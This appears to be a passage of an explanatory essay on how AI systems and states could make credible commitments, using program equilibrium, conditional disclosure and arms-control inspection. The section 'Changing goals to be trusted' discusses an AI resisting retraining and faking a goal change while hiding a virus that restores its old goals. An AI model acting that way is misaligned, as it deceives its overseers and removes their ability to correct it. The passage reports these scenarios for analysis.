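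A developer might instead make promises to its own AI systems, such as a promise to pay a system that admits to having goals the developer did not intend. The system would have to admit this first, and the developer could then retrain it and keep the money. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Storing them costs little, so Anthropic has little reason to break this promise, and a more expensive one would better test whether the company keeps its promises to its models.

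Reputation could enforce some promises, because later models may learn from public records how a developer treated earlier ones. Suppose keeping a promise lowers a developer's payoff by 1 now, while its models' trust raises that payoff by 0.2 in every later round. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later gains are worth 1.8 today, so the developer should keep its word. It would have less reason to do so if it expected to need no more cooperation from its models, or if it thought nobody would find out.

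A developer could also give the money to an independent trustee, whom a court could compel to pay. This would protect the system if the developer changed its mind, but not if the law changed. The system would also have to believe that the trustee existed, which may be difficult if the developer routinely tests its models with invented documents.

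## Promises written into readable code

A court can make a trustee pay what a developer promised to an AI system, but two powerful AI systems may have no court that can enforce their promises to each other. They might still make credible promises if each could read the program that will decide what the other does. Each program could then make its restraint depend on finding a promise of restraint in the other's code. *Math for AI safety* (2026) suggests games between such programs as a natural model of how AI agents will deal with one another.

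### A program that spares only its copy

In an ordinary game, each player chooses an action. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each player instead submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing the action. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player could gain by changing only their own program. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, trace the idea to a 1988 article by J. V. Howard.

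Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma compares its own text with the other program's. In the first-strike game, it would wait if the texts were identical and strike otherwise. If A and B both submit it, the texts match, both wait, and each side gets 0.5. If A submits anything else, B's program strikes. A then gets 0.4 if its own program strikes and 0.25 if it waits, so A cannot gain by changing its program, and neither can B.

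B's program reads A's before either side moves, so it responds to an aggressive program at the same moment as the attack. Unlike the gunslingers, B can therefore punish an attack without having to survive it first.

The programs also make more settlements safe. In the ordinary game, no split gives both sides enough to forgo a first strike. When the two sides' programs match, a side that switches to a different program gets at most 0.4, so they can keep any split that gives each at least 0.4. This restores the whole bargaining range from 0.4 to 0.6.

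War, like peace, is a program equilibrium, because if B submits a program that always strikes, A can do no better than to strike as well.

### The commitment folk theorem

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) extends the idea from programs to commitment devices, which are anything that chooses a player's action in response to the other player's device. In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards anyone else. Each spouse does at least as well with a flexible lawyer as with any other choice, whatever the other spouse does.

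Their theorem applies to every two-player game with a finite number of actions. For each such game, some set of devices lets the players reach, in equilibrium, any pair of average payoffs that meets two conditions. The players must be able to produce those payoffs by coordinating their actions, and each must get at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. In the first-strike game, the least each player must get is 0.4. Each player can still play the game without a device.

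The devices must respond to each other rather than to each other's final actions, or they may contradict each other. If two shops both advertise that they will charge $50 less than any competitor, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) gives a similar example of two people planning a holiday, where one will go only if the other goes, and the other will go only if the first stays at home. Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by having each advertisement set a definite price for every text the competitor might print.

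The theorem doesn't determine which settlement the players reach. If A's program accepted only a 60–40 split in A's favour and B's accepted only an even one, the programs would not match and the two sides would fight. Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a buyer and a seller in an office full of contracts, who make a sale only if both sign the same one. They expect ordinary talk to be enough for the two to agree on which to sign. Each party would still prefer the contract that favours it, but talk is more useful here than it was for revealing resolve, because both lose if they sign different contracts.

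### Lotteries enforced by code

Tennenholtz had already proved a similar theorem, but his players could randomise only independently of each other. Suppose two players get 2 each if both fight and nothing if both give way. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. When they randomise independently, the highest equal payoff they can average is 3.125 each, because they sometimes both fight and sometimes both give way. With a joint lottery over who gives way, each averages 5.

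Kalai and colleagues show how to hold such a lottery without a neutral person to run it. Two people who both want something indivisible, such as custody of a child, each seal the number 1 or 2 in an envelope. Their contract gives it to one of them if the numbers match and to the other if they differ. Either person can make the draw fair by picking a number at random, whatever the other writes. Programs could replace the envelopes with cryptography. For example, each could publish a large number that is the product of either two or three primes, and nobody else could tell which until the program revealed the factors.

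The same method can produce uneven odds, such as the 60–40 odds of the war over a throne. Each program could submit a secret digit from 0 to 9. A would take the throne if the last digit of their sum was 0 to 5, and B would take it if that digit was 6 to 9.

This makes the draw fair, but a losing B could still do better by fighting, which is the problem Powell saw. In the model of Kalai and colleagues, the game ends once the devices have acted. But in a contest for a real throne, B's program would have to keep control of B's forces for as long as B could fight.

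### Programs that need not be identical

A program that spares only its exact copy is too fragile for practical use, as Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) note in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. If B's engineers added a comment to the code or wrote it in another language, the texts would no longer match, and both programs would attack even though both sides wanted peace.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, whose move depends on what the other program will do, however that program is written. In the first-strike game, FairBot would search for a mathematical proof that the other program will wait, then wait if it finds one and strike if it doesn't. If the other program always strikes, there is no valid proof that it will wait, so FairBot also strikes and gets 0.4 instead of the 0.25 it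 would get by waiting.

Two FairBots would both wait, though this is harder to see. A's program waits only if it can prove that B's will, and B's waits only if it can prove that A's will, so neither seems able to go first. When Critch and colleagues put a version of this puzzle to about 100 computer science students and faculty, around 95% predicted that the search for a proof would fail. It succeeds because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can also prove P.

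Let P be "both programs wait". If a proof of P exists, both programs will find it and wait, which makes P true. Anyone can prove this implication by reading the code, so by Löb's theorem P is provable. Both programs therefore find a proof and wait, and each side gets 0.5.

This reasoning is valid, though it looks circular. The proof of the theorem uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If S is provable, both programs wait." Suppose S is provable. The programs can then use S to prove that both will wait, and once they find that proof, they wait. So if S is provable, both programs wait. That statement is S, so this argument proves S. Since S is provable, both programs wait.

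The original FairBot had unlimited time to search for a proof. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the result for programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length. Both programs wait if the limit is high enough, but if it is too low, neither finds a proof and both strike. Trying every possible proof would take far too long, but Critch and colleagues point out that two programs could check a known proof first and finish in a fraction of a second.

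Critch and colleagues also consider a program that waits unless it can prove that the other will strike. It looks more peaceful than FairBot, but with a long enough search, two such programs attack each other. Let P now be the statement "both programs strike". A proof of P would make both programs strike, so P is provable by Löb's theorem. Critch and colleagues suggest that two institutions which cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other could turn on each other in the same way once they became transparent. They advise institutions that expect to reveal their inner workings to adopt a policy like FairBot's first.

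Waiting unconditionally is not safe either. Barasz and colleagues prefer a program called PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot but takes advantage of a program that always cooperates. In the first-strike game, PrudentBot would attack a side that had promised to wait whatever happened, leaving that side with 0.25.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) replaced the search for a proof with simulation. His program waits with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would act against it and copies that action. If A and B both use it, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on. Each program in the chain has a 5% chance of waiting without running another, so the chain ends after 20 programs on average. The last program waits and each earlier one copies that decision, so A's real program waits too. B's does the same, and each side gets 0.5.

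An opponent that always strikes will catch this program waiting 5% of the time. On average the opponent gets

0.05 × 0.55 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.4075

This is less than the 0.5 it could have had from peace. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer note in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that programs of this kind treat two opponents the same way if they act the same way, so adding a comment to the code no longer starts a war.

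Trained neural networks are much harder to read than these short programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes them as masses of numbers that other agents cannot interpret. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can verify the behaviour of every possible program. It proposes writing each agent's policy as ordinary code and letting language models interpret it, which gives up the certainty of a proof. FairBot would attack a peaceful network that it could not analyse. A could simulate B's network without understanding it, but B would have to give A a working copy, which A could also use to rehearse an attack.

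### Reading a program and keeping it in place

In all these models, the submitted programs are final. Tennenholtz notes that the computer that runs the programs need not have any authority to carry out the actions they select. Something else must make A do what its program selects. If A can replace its program at will, showing it to B is only cheap talk. A could show B a peaceful program, replace it after B had read it, and strike. A would then get 0.55 and B 0.25.

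A program that A cannot replace is also of little use if B cannot read it, because B's program then has nothing to respond to. Economists disagree about whether hidden commitments can have any effect. Kalai and colleagues cite one paper arguing that secretly delegating a decision to an agent cannot really change the equilibrium of a game, and another arguing that it can under a stricter definition of equilibrium. B can rely on A's program in the first-strike game only if B can read it and knows that it controls A's weapons and that A cannot replace it.

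B does better by submitting the peaceful program than one that always strikes, as long as it thinks the chance that A will swap its own program and strike is below 40%. The peaceful program gives B 0.5 if A keeps its program in place and 0.25 if A swaps it and strikes. A program that always strikes gives B 0.4.

An outside enforcer would remove the need to read code. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, by Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), agents propose actions, and each then decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If all commit, the environment makes them carry it out. This works well in a simulation, where the programmer controls the environment, but two rival powers would have to find or build such an enforcer. With readable programs, each side would have the smaller task of keeping one known program in charge of its weapons.

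Frequent inspection might be enough to let B rely on A's program. If A needed a week to replace the program and B could reread it every day, B would see the change in time to respond. Critch and colleagues imagine two institutions whose rules, culture and staff lead each to cooperate once it knows the other will. After inspecting each other, both sign a statement predicting that they will cooperate. The statement is not a contract and adds no means of enforcement, but each institution can rely on it because the other cannot change its culture and staff overnight. An AI system, however, might be able to load a different program in seconds.

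### Holding a rising power to its share

In the first-strike game, the programs need to stay in place only while a surprise attack is possible, but a rising power's promise has to last much longer. In the preventive war example, both sides would prefer peace if A took 0.34 of every prize, but A could take 0.56 once it is strong.

Suppose A submits a program that takes 0.34 in every round, as long as B's program accepts this division. If A's program stays in control, both sides do better than they would by fighting, so B doesn't attack.

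Daily inspection would not protect B here. B would notice if A replaced the program in the next round, but by then a war would be worth only 2.4 to B, and B would do better to accept 0.44 of each prize. B has to know in the first round that A cannot replace the program later, when A would gain 0.22 a round from replacing it.

A promise that expires can still prevent a war if A gives up enough while the promise binds it. If the program held A to 0.34 for the first eight rounds, B would get slightly more from peace than from attacking, even if A took 0.56 in every later round. If the program gave B the whole prize while it lasted, three rounds would be enough, and A would still get about 4.1 in total, compared with 2.4 from an immediate war.

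B might instead fear that the promise could disappear at any time, for example when A's developers release a new version. With A's share at 0.34, B should keep the peace only if the promise has at least a 91% chance of surviving each round. That standard is hard for AI systems to meet because developers often retrain and replace them. A could also leave the promise in the original system and give its weapons to a copy that lacked it, so the promise would have to bind whichever system controlled A's weapons and computing power.

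### A successor built by both sides

The two sides could instead build a new system together, write the treaty into it, and give it control of everything they might fight with. In the example of preventive war, the new system would give A 0.34 of each prize and the other side 0.66. A's expected growth in strength would no longer matter, because A would have no forces of its own. Any permanent share for A between 0.24 and 0.44 would leave both sides better off than war.

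The handover could cause a war. If B gave up its forces first, A could attack before giving up its own. The two sides could transfer their forces in small steps, so that no single step shifted much power. But they would have to finish before A's rise, and in the example they have only one round. B would also need to know that A had kept nothing back and could not build a second system later. Each side would have to check the successor for instructions the other had hidden in it.

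The treaty would also have to specify shares of the prize, rather than weights on each side's payoff. Suppose it told the successor to maximise 0.34 times A's payoff plus 0.66 times B's. If both sides value every part of the prize equally, each part adds more to this total when B gets it, so the successor would give B everything.

### Changing goals to be trusted

A could also make its promise believable by changing what it wants. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) considers an AI system that promises a reward for good treatment. Others don't believe the promise, because the system gains nothing by giving the reward once they have treated it well. The system could solve this by changing its goals so that breaking its promise would be worse for it than giving the reward. In the example of preventive war, A could give itself a penalty of more than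 0.22 for every round in which it took more than 0.34. It would then prefer to keep its promise even after it had become strong.

A system that pursues a goal normally has good reason to protect that goal from change. Miller and colleagues argue that it should nevertheless change the goal if others will respond in a way that serves the old one better. Judged by its original goals, A gets 3.4 if it changes them and 2.4 if B attacks. The change is likely to help A only if A cares how others will treat it and they can at least partly observe its goals. A system already far stronger than everyone else would have no reason to change its goals, so A would have to do so before its rise.

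A change of goals might survive retraining and copying better than a fixed rule would. A system that wanted to leave B 0.66 of each prize would have reason to give its copies and successors the same goal, and to resist anyone who tried to remove it. But this helps only if the AI system is a party in its own right. If a state owns the system, the state's goals have not changed, and the state will want to retrain the system once it is strong. If a system could successfully resist retraining, its developers also could not correct any mistakes they had made in it.

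Later bargains could undo the change too. Miller and colleagues imagine an alliance between a system that wants only paperclips and one that wants only thumbtacks. To trust each other, both adopt a goal that weights the two products equally. They then meet a powerful third system that likes thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Under their mixed goal, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of all paperclips, so they agree. The paperclip system ends up opposed to paperclips, although it accepted every change voluntarily. It could have protected itself by ruling out any later change that would mean fewer paperclips. Its ally would instead want to rule out any later change that gave less weight to thumbtacks.

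A would do best by only pretending to change its goals. It could alter them in full view of B while hiding a virus that would restore the old ones once A was strong. Miller and colleagues add that even the altered system could not be sure whether its earlier self had hidden such a virus, and would have to spend resources searching for it. Even so, if the change will either last forever or fail in the next round, B does better to keep the peace as long as it thinks the change has at least about an even chance of lasting.

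Miller and colleagues argue without a full model or an experiment, and they assume that a system can rewrite its goals precisely and prove to others that it has. This ability would also affect trust between systems that had not changed their goals. A system that broke a promise could regain trust by rewriting its goals, so the threat of losing its reputation would do less to keep it honest. Others would also lose trust in a system that refused to rewrite its goals, because they would wonder why it had not made itself honest when it could.

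## Disclosing private information through inspection

Refusing to disclose private information can arouse suspicion, just as refusing to rewrite one's goals can. Economists argue that if a seller could easily prove a product is good but doesn't, buyers conclude it is bad. If this holds for war too, two AI systems that could open themselves to inspection might each do so, in which case private information would no longer lead them to fight.

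### Why silence can reveal weakness

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) describes a salesman who shows a customer a chart of one furnace's lifetime costs. A customer who knows that the salesman has such charts for every model should wonder about the ones he didn't show.

Suppose B's chance of winning a war could be 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%, and A thinks each is equally likely. War would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, and the two sides settle by giving B a share equal to A's estimate of B's chance of winning. If no type of B disclosed anything, A would estimate 50% and offer B 0.5. The strongest type does better by proving its strength and getting 0.8. A then knows that a silent B is not the strongest type, so its estimate for a silent B drops to 40%. This gives the 60% type a reason to disclose,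 which lowers the estimate to 30%, and then the 40% type discloses too. Only the weakest type stays silent, so A can infer its type from its silence. Economists call this process unraveling.

Unraveling can reveal B's type when cheap talk cannot, because a weak B can claim to be strong but cannot prove it. B discloses its type voluntarily, and once A knows it, neither side has a reason to fight.

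The argument requires that proof cannot be faked and that A knows B can provide it. Suppose half of all Bs, whatever their strength, had no way to prove it. A silent B might then be a strong one without proof, so A's estimate for a silent B would settle at 43%. The 40% type would stay silent even if it had proof, because A would overestimate it. The two stronger types would fight if they had no proof, because war is worth 0.7 or 0.5 to them, more than A would offer. War would break out a quarter of the time.

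Disclosure must also reduce the discloser's payoff only slightly. The strongest type gets 0.8 by disclosing and 0.7 by fighting, so it gains only 0.1, half of what the two sides save by keeping the peace. If disclosing reduced its payoff by more than 0.1, it would rather fight.

A third condition concerns which types want to be mistaken for which others. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), the extended version of DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), cites a proof that full unraveling is certain if these wishes never form a circle. They would form one if a weak B wanted to look strong to deter an attack, while a strong B wanted to look weak to lure A into a trap. A could then draw no clear conclusion from B's silence.

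Finally, B must gain something from disclosing its strength. If A makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, it will demand as much as B would concede without fighting, so a strong B gets only its value for war whether or not it discloses. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases like this, in which the side that receives the information would use it to leave the other with the bare minimum. It finds that in some equilibria the side with the evidence may be worse off than if it had none.

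The earlier example of a resolute B, which concedes at most 0.6, and an irresolute B, which concedes up to 0.9, shows how this can happen. If A thinks there is a 70% chance that B is resolute, it makes the safe demand of 0.6, and either type keeps 0.4. If B can prove its resolve and A expects a resolute B to do so, A demands 0.9 from a silent B. The resolute type proves its resolve and still keeps 0.4, but the irresolute type keeps only 0.1. The safe demand already avoided war, so the only effect of letting B prove its resolve is to move part of the prize from an irresolute B to A.

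### An army with a weak point

DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example in which the two sides could avoid war if B disclosed its strength, but B won't. They adapt it from Slantchev and Tarar. B wins a war with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and each side's cost is 0.1. A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is strong. It can offer B 0.6, which both types accept, or 0.2, which only a weak B accepts. The low offer brings A an average of

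0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

This is more than the 0.4 that A would keep after the high offer, so A offers 0.2, and a strong B fights. In general, if pS and pW are the strong and weak types' chances of winning, A makes the low offer when the probability that B is strong is below

(pS − pW) / (pS − pW + cA + cB)

With these numbers the threshold is two thirds.

B's army also has a weak point, which could be in either of two places. A can make a sneak attack on one of them whether or not there is a war. Suppose A would gain 0.1 and B would lose 0.2 if A guessed correctly, and A would lose 0.15 if it guessed wrong. A doesn't know where the weak point is, so it would lose 0.025 on average by guessing, and it attacks neither place.

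B can prove its strength only by letting in inspectors, who would also find its weak point. If a strong B let them in, A would raise its offer to 0.6 and then attack the weak point, leaving B with 0.4. A strong B gets 0.6 by keeping inspectors out and fighting, so it keeps them out. A therefore cannot conclude that B is weak when B keeps inspectors out, and war occurs in 30% of cases.

Both sides could do better than war. War with a strong B leaves A with only 0.2, so A would promise to leave the weak point alone in return for the truth about B's army. But once A knew where the weak point was, it would gain 0.1 by breaking the promise. B's private information causes the war, but B doesn't disclose it because A can't commit to keeping its promise.

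If B could prove its strength without exposing the weak point, and also got some share of the savings from peace, the ordinary unraveling argument would apply. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that this kind of partial disclosure does not always work. In their example, a village sits at the foot of a mountain and its warriors camp somewhere above. Warriors who camp higher up are stronger, and an enemy who knew where the camp was would land paratroopers beside it. A village with strong warriors discloses their position, because this gets it better terms and any landing would be far from its homes. A village with weak warriors stays silent, because paratroopers would land close to its homes. Some silent villages still end up at war, even though a village can disclose as much or as little as it likes.

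### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton's remedy is conditional disclosure, in which B reveals its information only if A is already bound to a stated agreement on how to use it. They extend the commitment devices of Kalai and colleagues so that each device also controls disclosure of its owner's type.

Suppose both sides submit devices that stop A from attacking the weak point and give B 0.65 if it proves strong and 0.25 if it proves weak. The table compares this with the alternatives.

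| | A's average payoff | Strong B | Weak B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody discloses** | 0.62 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| **A strong B discloses with no conditions** | 0.71 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| **Both types disclose on agreed conditions** | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

Everyone does better with conditional disclosure than with silence, because there is no war.

Each device first checks the other. If they match, B's device discloses B's type, and both carry out the terms for that type. If A has submitted a different device, B's device discloses nothing and refuses any offer. A then gets an average of 0.48 from war, so it does better to submit the agreed device. B can punish A this way without revealing anything about its own army. If B's device disclosed before checking, A could submit a different device and still learn where to attack.

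With more than two players, those whose devices match share their secrets with each other but not with the player who broke the agreement. They can then plan the punishment together while that player remains uncertain about what it faces. They do not need to know that player's type, because the punishment must be severe enough to deter every type it could be.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the players can reach a set of payoffs in equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions. First, the players can produce the payoffs by coordinating their actions, using a shared random signal if necessary. Second, each type of each player expects at least as much as it could secure if the others shared their information among themselves, told it nothing and tried to minimise its payoff. Any efficient outcome that meets the second condition can therefore occur in equilibrium, including a peace in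 which no type of B ever fights.

An earlier theorem by Françoise Forges (2013) covers players who can bind themselves but cannot prove their types. It adds a third condition, incentive compatibility, which requires that no type gain by pretending to be another. The agreement in the table does not meet it, because a weak B that claimed to be strong would get 0.65 instead of 0.25. If A had to rely on B's word, an agreement that always avoided war would have to give both types the same share. A strong B would not accept less than 0.6, leaving A at most 0.4, but A can get 0.48 by fighting whichever type it faces. So under Forges's conditions, no agreement could rule out war in this example. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop the third condition because a weak B's device has to prove B's type before it can collect anything.

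The theorem shows that peace is possible, but not that the parties will reach it. The outcome in which nobody discloses and a strong B fights also meets both conditions, so it is an equilibrium. The agreement may also leave one side worse off. DiGiovanni and Clifton's terms give B a share equal to its chance of winning, which is 0.7 or 0.3. A would then average 0.58, less than the 0.62 it gets when nobody discloses. A accepts only because B's device would otherwise refuse every offer, so B can use conditional disclosure to get better terms as well as to avoid war.

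DiGiovanni and Clifton also write a program that does this without needing an exact match. They adapt Oesterheld's program, which sometimes waits without running its opponent. Their version must sometimes disclose its owner's secret unconditionally, or two such programs would run each other forever. If it does so with 1% probability at each step, an opponent can gain at most about 2% of the highest payoff in the game by exploiting it. The average loss is small, but a side with one vital secret might not accept any chance of disclosing it and getting nothing in return.

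The 2023 paper describes all this as an ideal that neither human institutions nor AI systems were yet transparent enough, or good enough at making binding commitments, to meet.

### Inspection in arms control

Arms control negotiators have faced a version of the weak-point problem for a century. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this problem is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is keeping to the limits, but not so much that the other side would gain by attacking it. States cannot reach an agreement if no level of inspection meets both requirements.

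Suppose two sides, A and B, are dividing a stream of prizes worth 10, with a discount factor of 0.9. War now would be worth 5 to A and 3 to B. B could try to arm in secret at a cost of 0.1 a round, with a 20% chance of success each time, and a newly armed B could expect 8. Under Coe and Vaynman's conditions, if A has at least a 31% chance of detecting the attempt in each round, it can deter B from cheating.

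Suppose inspectors capable of this would also learn enough about B's bases to raise A's value for war to 6 and lower B's to 2. A would then demand more to keep the peace, leaving less to reward B for not arming, so the required chance of detection would rise to 43%. If the inspections raised A's value for war above about 6.1, no deal would be possible, however reliably they detected cheating, because no division would both keep A from attacking and keep B from expelling the inspectors and arming openly.

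Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether B was arming, a deal would always be possible, even if B could arm quickly and gain a decisive advantage, because there could be enough inspectors to detect any attempt. In their model, secret arming causes conflict only because the inspecting side cannot promise not to exploit the other information it sees.

Iraq's behaviour before the American invasion of 2003 is evidence that a state may resist inspections because they could reveal information useful to its enemies. Iraq had suspended its programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. To be sure that Iraq had no weapons, inspectors had to search Saddam's palaces and question the office responsible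 for hiding the weapons programmes, which also handled his personal security. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

Senior American officials took Iraq's refusal to disclose information as evidence that it had weapons. That inference follows from the unraveling argument, but it was wrong because disclosure would have harmed Iraq even though it had no weapons to hide. Some intelligence analysts pointed out at the time that Iraq could have other reasons to refuse. But Iraq also planned to restart its weapons programmes once sanctions ended, so American suspicions about its intentions were justified.

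Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They reached no such agreement on armies or air forces, where limits would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would reveal how poorly prepared it was. The First Lord of the Admiralty referred to the "bareness of the cupboard", and ministers feared that France would lose faith in Britain's promise to defend it. The United States worried that Japan would learn too much about its defences in the Philippines.

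The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles shows that better-designed inspections can make a deal possible. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them itself, and negotiators later agreed on narrower ones. At one Soviet factory, American inspectors used a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of missiles that were still allowed.

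These cases make it plausible that the trade-off between transparency and security often prevents agreement. They are weaker evidence that it is usually the main obstacle, because adversaries may not want a deal at all. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the technical problems of verification matter only once both sides are seriously open to an agreement, and that this condition does not seem to be met today.

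The trade-off may be severe for AI systems. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be worse when the weapon is small, quick to deploy, similar to civilian technology or kept close to other secrets. All of this could be true of a neural network. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that if a network has no cleanly separated parts, a system might have to share all of its parameters to prove one thing about itself. An adversary could then use those parameters to learn how to deceive the system, as well as how strong it is.

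### Revealing only what a bargain needs

To settle the dispute over the army, A needs to know whether B is strong, but not where B's weak point is. B could therefore look for a way to prove that it is strong without revealing its weak point.

DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest having copies of the two systems do the inspecting inside a secure box, where each can read the other's entire code but cannot act on the outside world. The copies report only what their owners' devices have agreed to disclose. If either copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. Erasing the box also erases what the copies learned, whereas human inspectors would remember what they saw.

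In the simplest case, the copies would report a single number, such as B's chance of winning. This keeps B's weak point secret only if the two sides agree on the question beforehand. If A's copy could ask how a war would go after an attack on one location, and then ask the same about another, A could compare the two numbers and learn where to attack. A could also infer B's overall strength from the number, since A knows its own, but the bargain requires B to reveal that anyway. The copies could instead report only the terms of settlement, which both sides would already have committed to accept.

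The box must keep its contents secret even if one side badly wants to get them out, and each side must believe that the other has put in a genuine copy. One advantage over a human mediator is that the box doesn't have to make any judgements, because the copies do the bargaining and the box only controls what leaves it.

A trusted intermediary could do the same job without new technology. It would inspect B and tell A only whether B had kept to the agreement. Coe and Vaynman say this would avoid the trade-off in principle. In practice, A may fear that the intermediary will hide evidence of cheating, and B may fear that A's spies will infiltrate it. Iraq's experience with United Nations inspectors made the second fear reasonable. An AI system could serve as the intermediary and delete what it learned, but each side would suspect a system that the other had built.

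Cryptography could reduce the need to trust anyone. Secure multi-party computation, which DiGiovanni and Clifton mention as a possible tool, lets several parties compute a result from their data without showing it to each other. For example, two millionaires can find out which of them is richer without revealing how much either has. A related method, the zero-knowledge proof, lets one party show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else. B could seal a file describing its forces, then prove that those forces give it at least a 70% chance of winning under an agreed formula.

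A and B would first have to agree on a formula for predicting wars, and nobody has one. The proof would also cover only the file, so A would still need some way to know that the file described B's real army. For now, these methods are better suited to facts that are easy to define, such as how many missiles B has or which program controls them. A missile count can be useful in a treaty, but it leaves much of the uncertainty about who would win.

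### Secrets that lose their value when shown

Some sources of strength survive disclosure. If B proves that it has a larger army or more factories, A cannot do much about it in the short term. Other sources of strength work only while A is unaware of them. A cyber weapon usually depends on a flaw in the target's software, which the target can repair once it learns of the flaw. A plan for a surprise attack, the position of a submarine and the ability to read an enemy's coded messages also depend on secrecy.

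Japan's plan in 1904 was a secret of this kind. Coe and Vaynman cite Slantchev (2010) and David Lindsey (2015), who show that a state may hide its strength, even if this leads to war, because an opponent that learned of it would take effective countermeasures.

Suppose an unused cyber weapon raises B's chance of winning from 30% to 70%, and war again reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. B expects 0.6 if it goes to war now and uses the weapon. If B shows A the weapon, A repairs the flaw it exploits, and B gets 0.3 in a settlement based on its remaining strength.

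A proof that revealed only the 70% figure would be safer for B, but might still not be safe enough. A would know that B had something powerful, and could look for it or disconnect its own most important systems. If these precautions cut B's chance of winning to 50%, B would get 0.5 in a settlement, which is still less than it could expect from going to war without offering the proof. B therefore needs A to be bound to the terms before A learns the figure. Even then, A may find the flaw a year later, and would gain by breaking the agreement if nothing still held it to the terms.

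B could prove that the weapon works by letting its copy attack a replica of A's network inside the box, with only the result coming out. But A would have to supply an accurate replica, which is itself a valuable secret, and A would gain by supplying one with better defences than the original.

Resolve is safer to disclose than a hidden weapon, because learning that B would bear heavy losses for the stakes does not help A win. States have trouble proving their resolve because inspectors cannot see what leaders are thinking. An AI system's resolve might be visible in its decision procedure. Inspection could then help most with the kind of private information that Fearon found hardest for states to communicate, provided the system could show how much it cared about the stakes without exposing everything else it knew.

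## How inspection and binding commitments can cause war

A system that can prove its resolve may also be able to prove that it has bound itself to fight if it gets less than it demands. An opponent that sees this no longer has to guess the system's limit, and can avoid war by giving way. But if both sides can bind themselves, they may make incompatible commitments, which are binding demands that cannot all be met. They then fight even though each fully knows the other's strength and resolve and both keep their word.

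### Two binding demands

Suppose an even split gives A and B 0.5 each, and war gives each 0.4. Either side can bind itself to fight unless it gets 0.58. If only A does this, B accepts the remaining 0.42 because war would give it 0.4. If both do, they fight because their demands add up to 1.16, more than the total of 1 available. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B stays flexible | B binds itself |
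|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.42, 0.58 |
| **A binds itself** | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Game theorists call this Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight at each other and the one who swerves loses. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side's best choice depends on the other's. There are two peaceful equilibria, in which one side binds itself and the other gives way, but the two sides may not agree on which of them should give way. There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which each side binds itself with a probability q that makes the other indifferent between its two choices:

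0.58(1 − q) + 0.4q = 0.5(1 − q) + 0.42q

This gives q = 0.8, so both sides bind themselves and fight 64% of the time. Each side gets about 0.44 on average, less than the 0.5 it would get if neither could make a binding demand. War is less likely when the demands are smaller. If each side could bind itself only to a demand of 0.55, it would do so half the time, and war would follow in 25% of cases.

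Thomas Schelling described the problem in 1960 as haggling by letter. If two people know each other's limits, whoever makes the first firm offer wins, because the other can only accept or refuse it. But if an offer binds its writer on signing and the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives, both can commit to incompatible offers, which makes a sale impossible.

*Causes of War*, a 2024 survey by Baliga and Sjöström, reviews formal models of this idea, beginning with Vincent Crawford's in 1982. In Crawford's model, an attempt to commit may fail, for example because a leader who has sworn not to retreat finds that retreating would cause little loss of face. Ellingsen and Miettinen showed in 2008 that if an attempt takes a small amount of resources, both sides will make one. Each will demand the most that a flexible opponent would concede, so war occurs if both attempts succeed.

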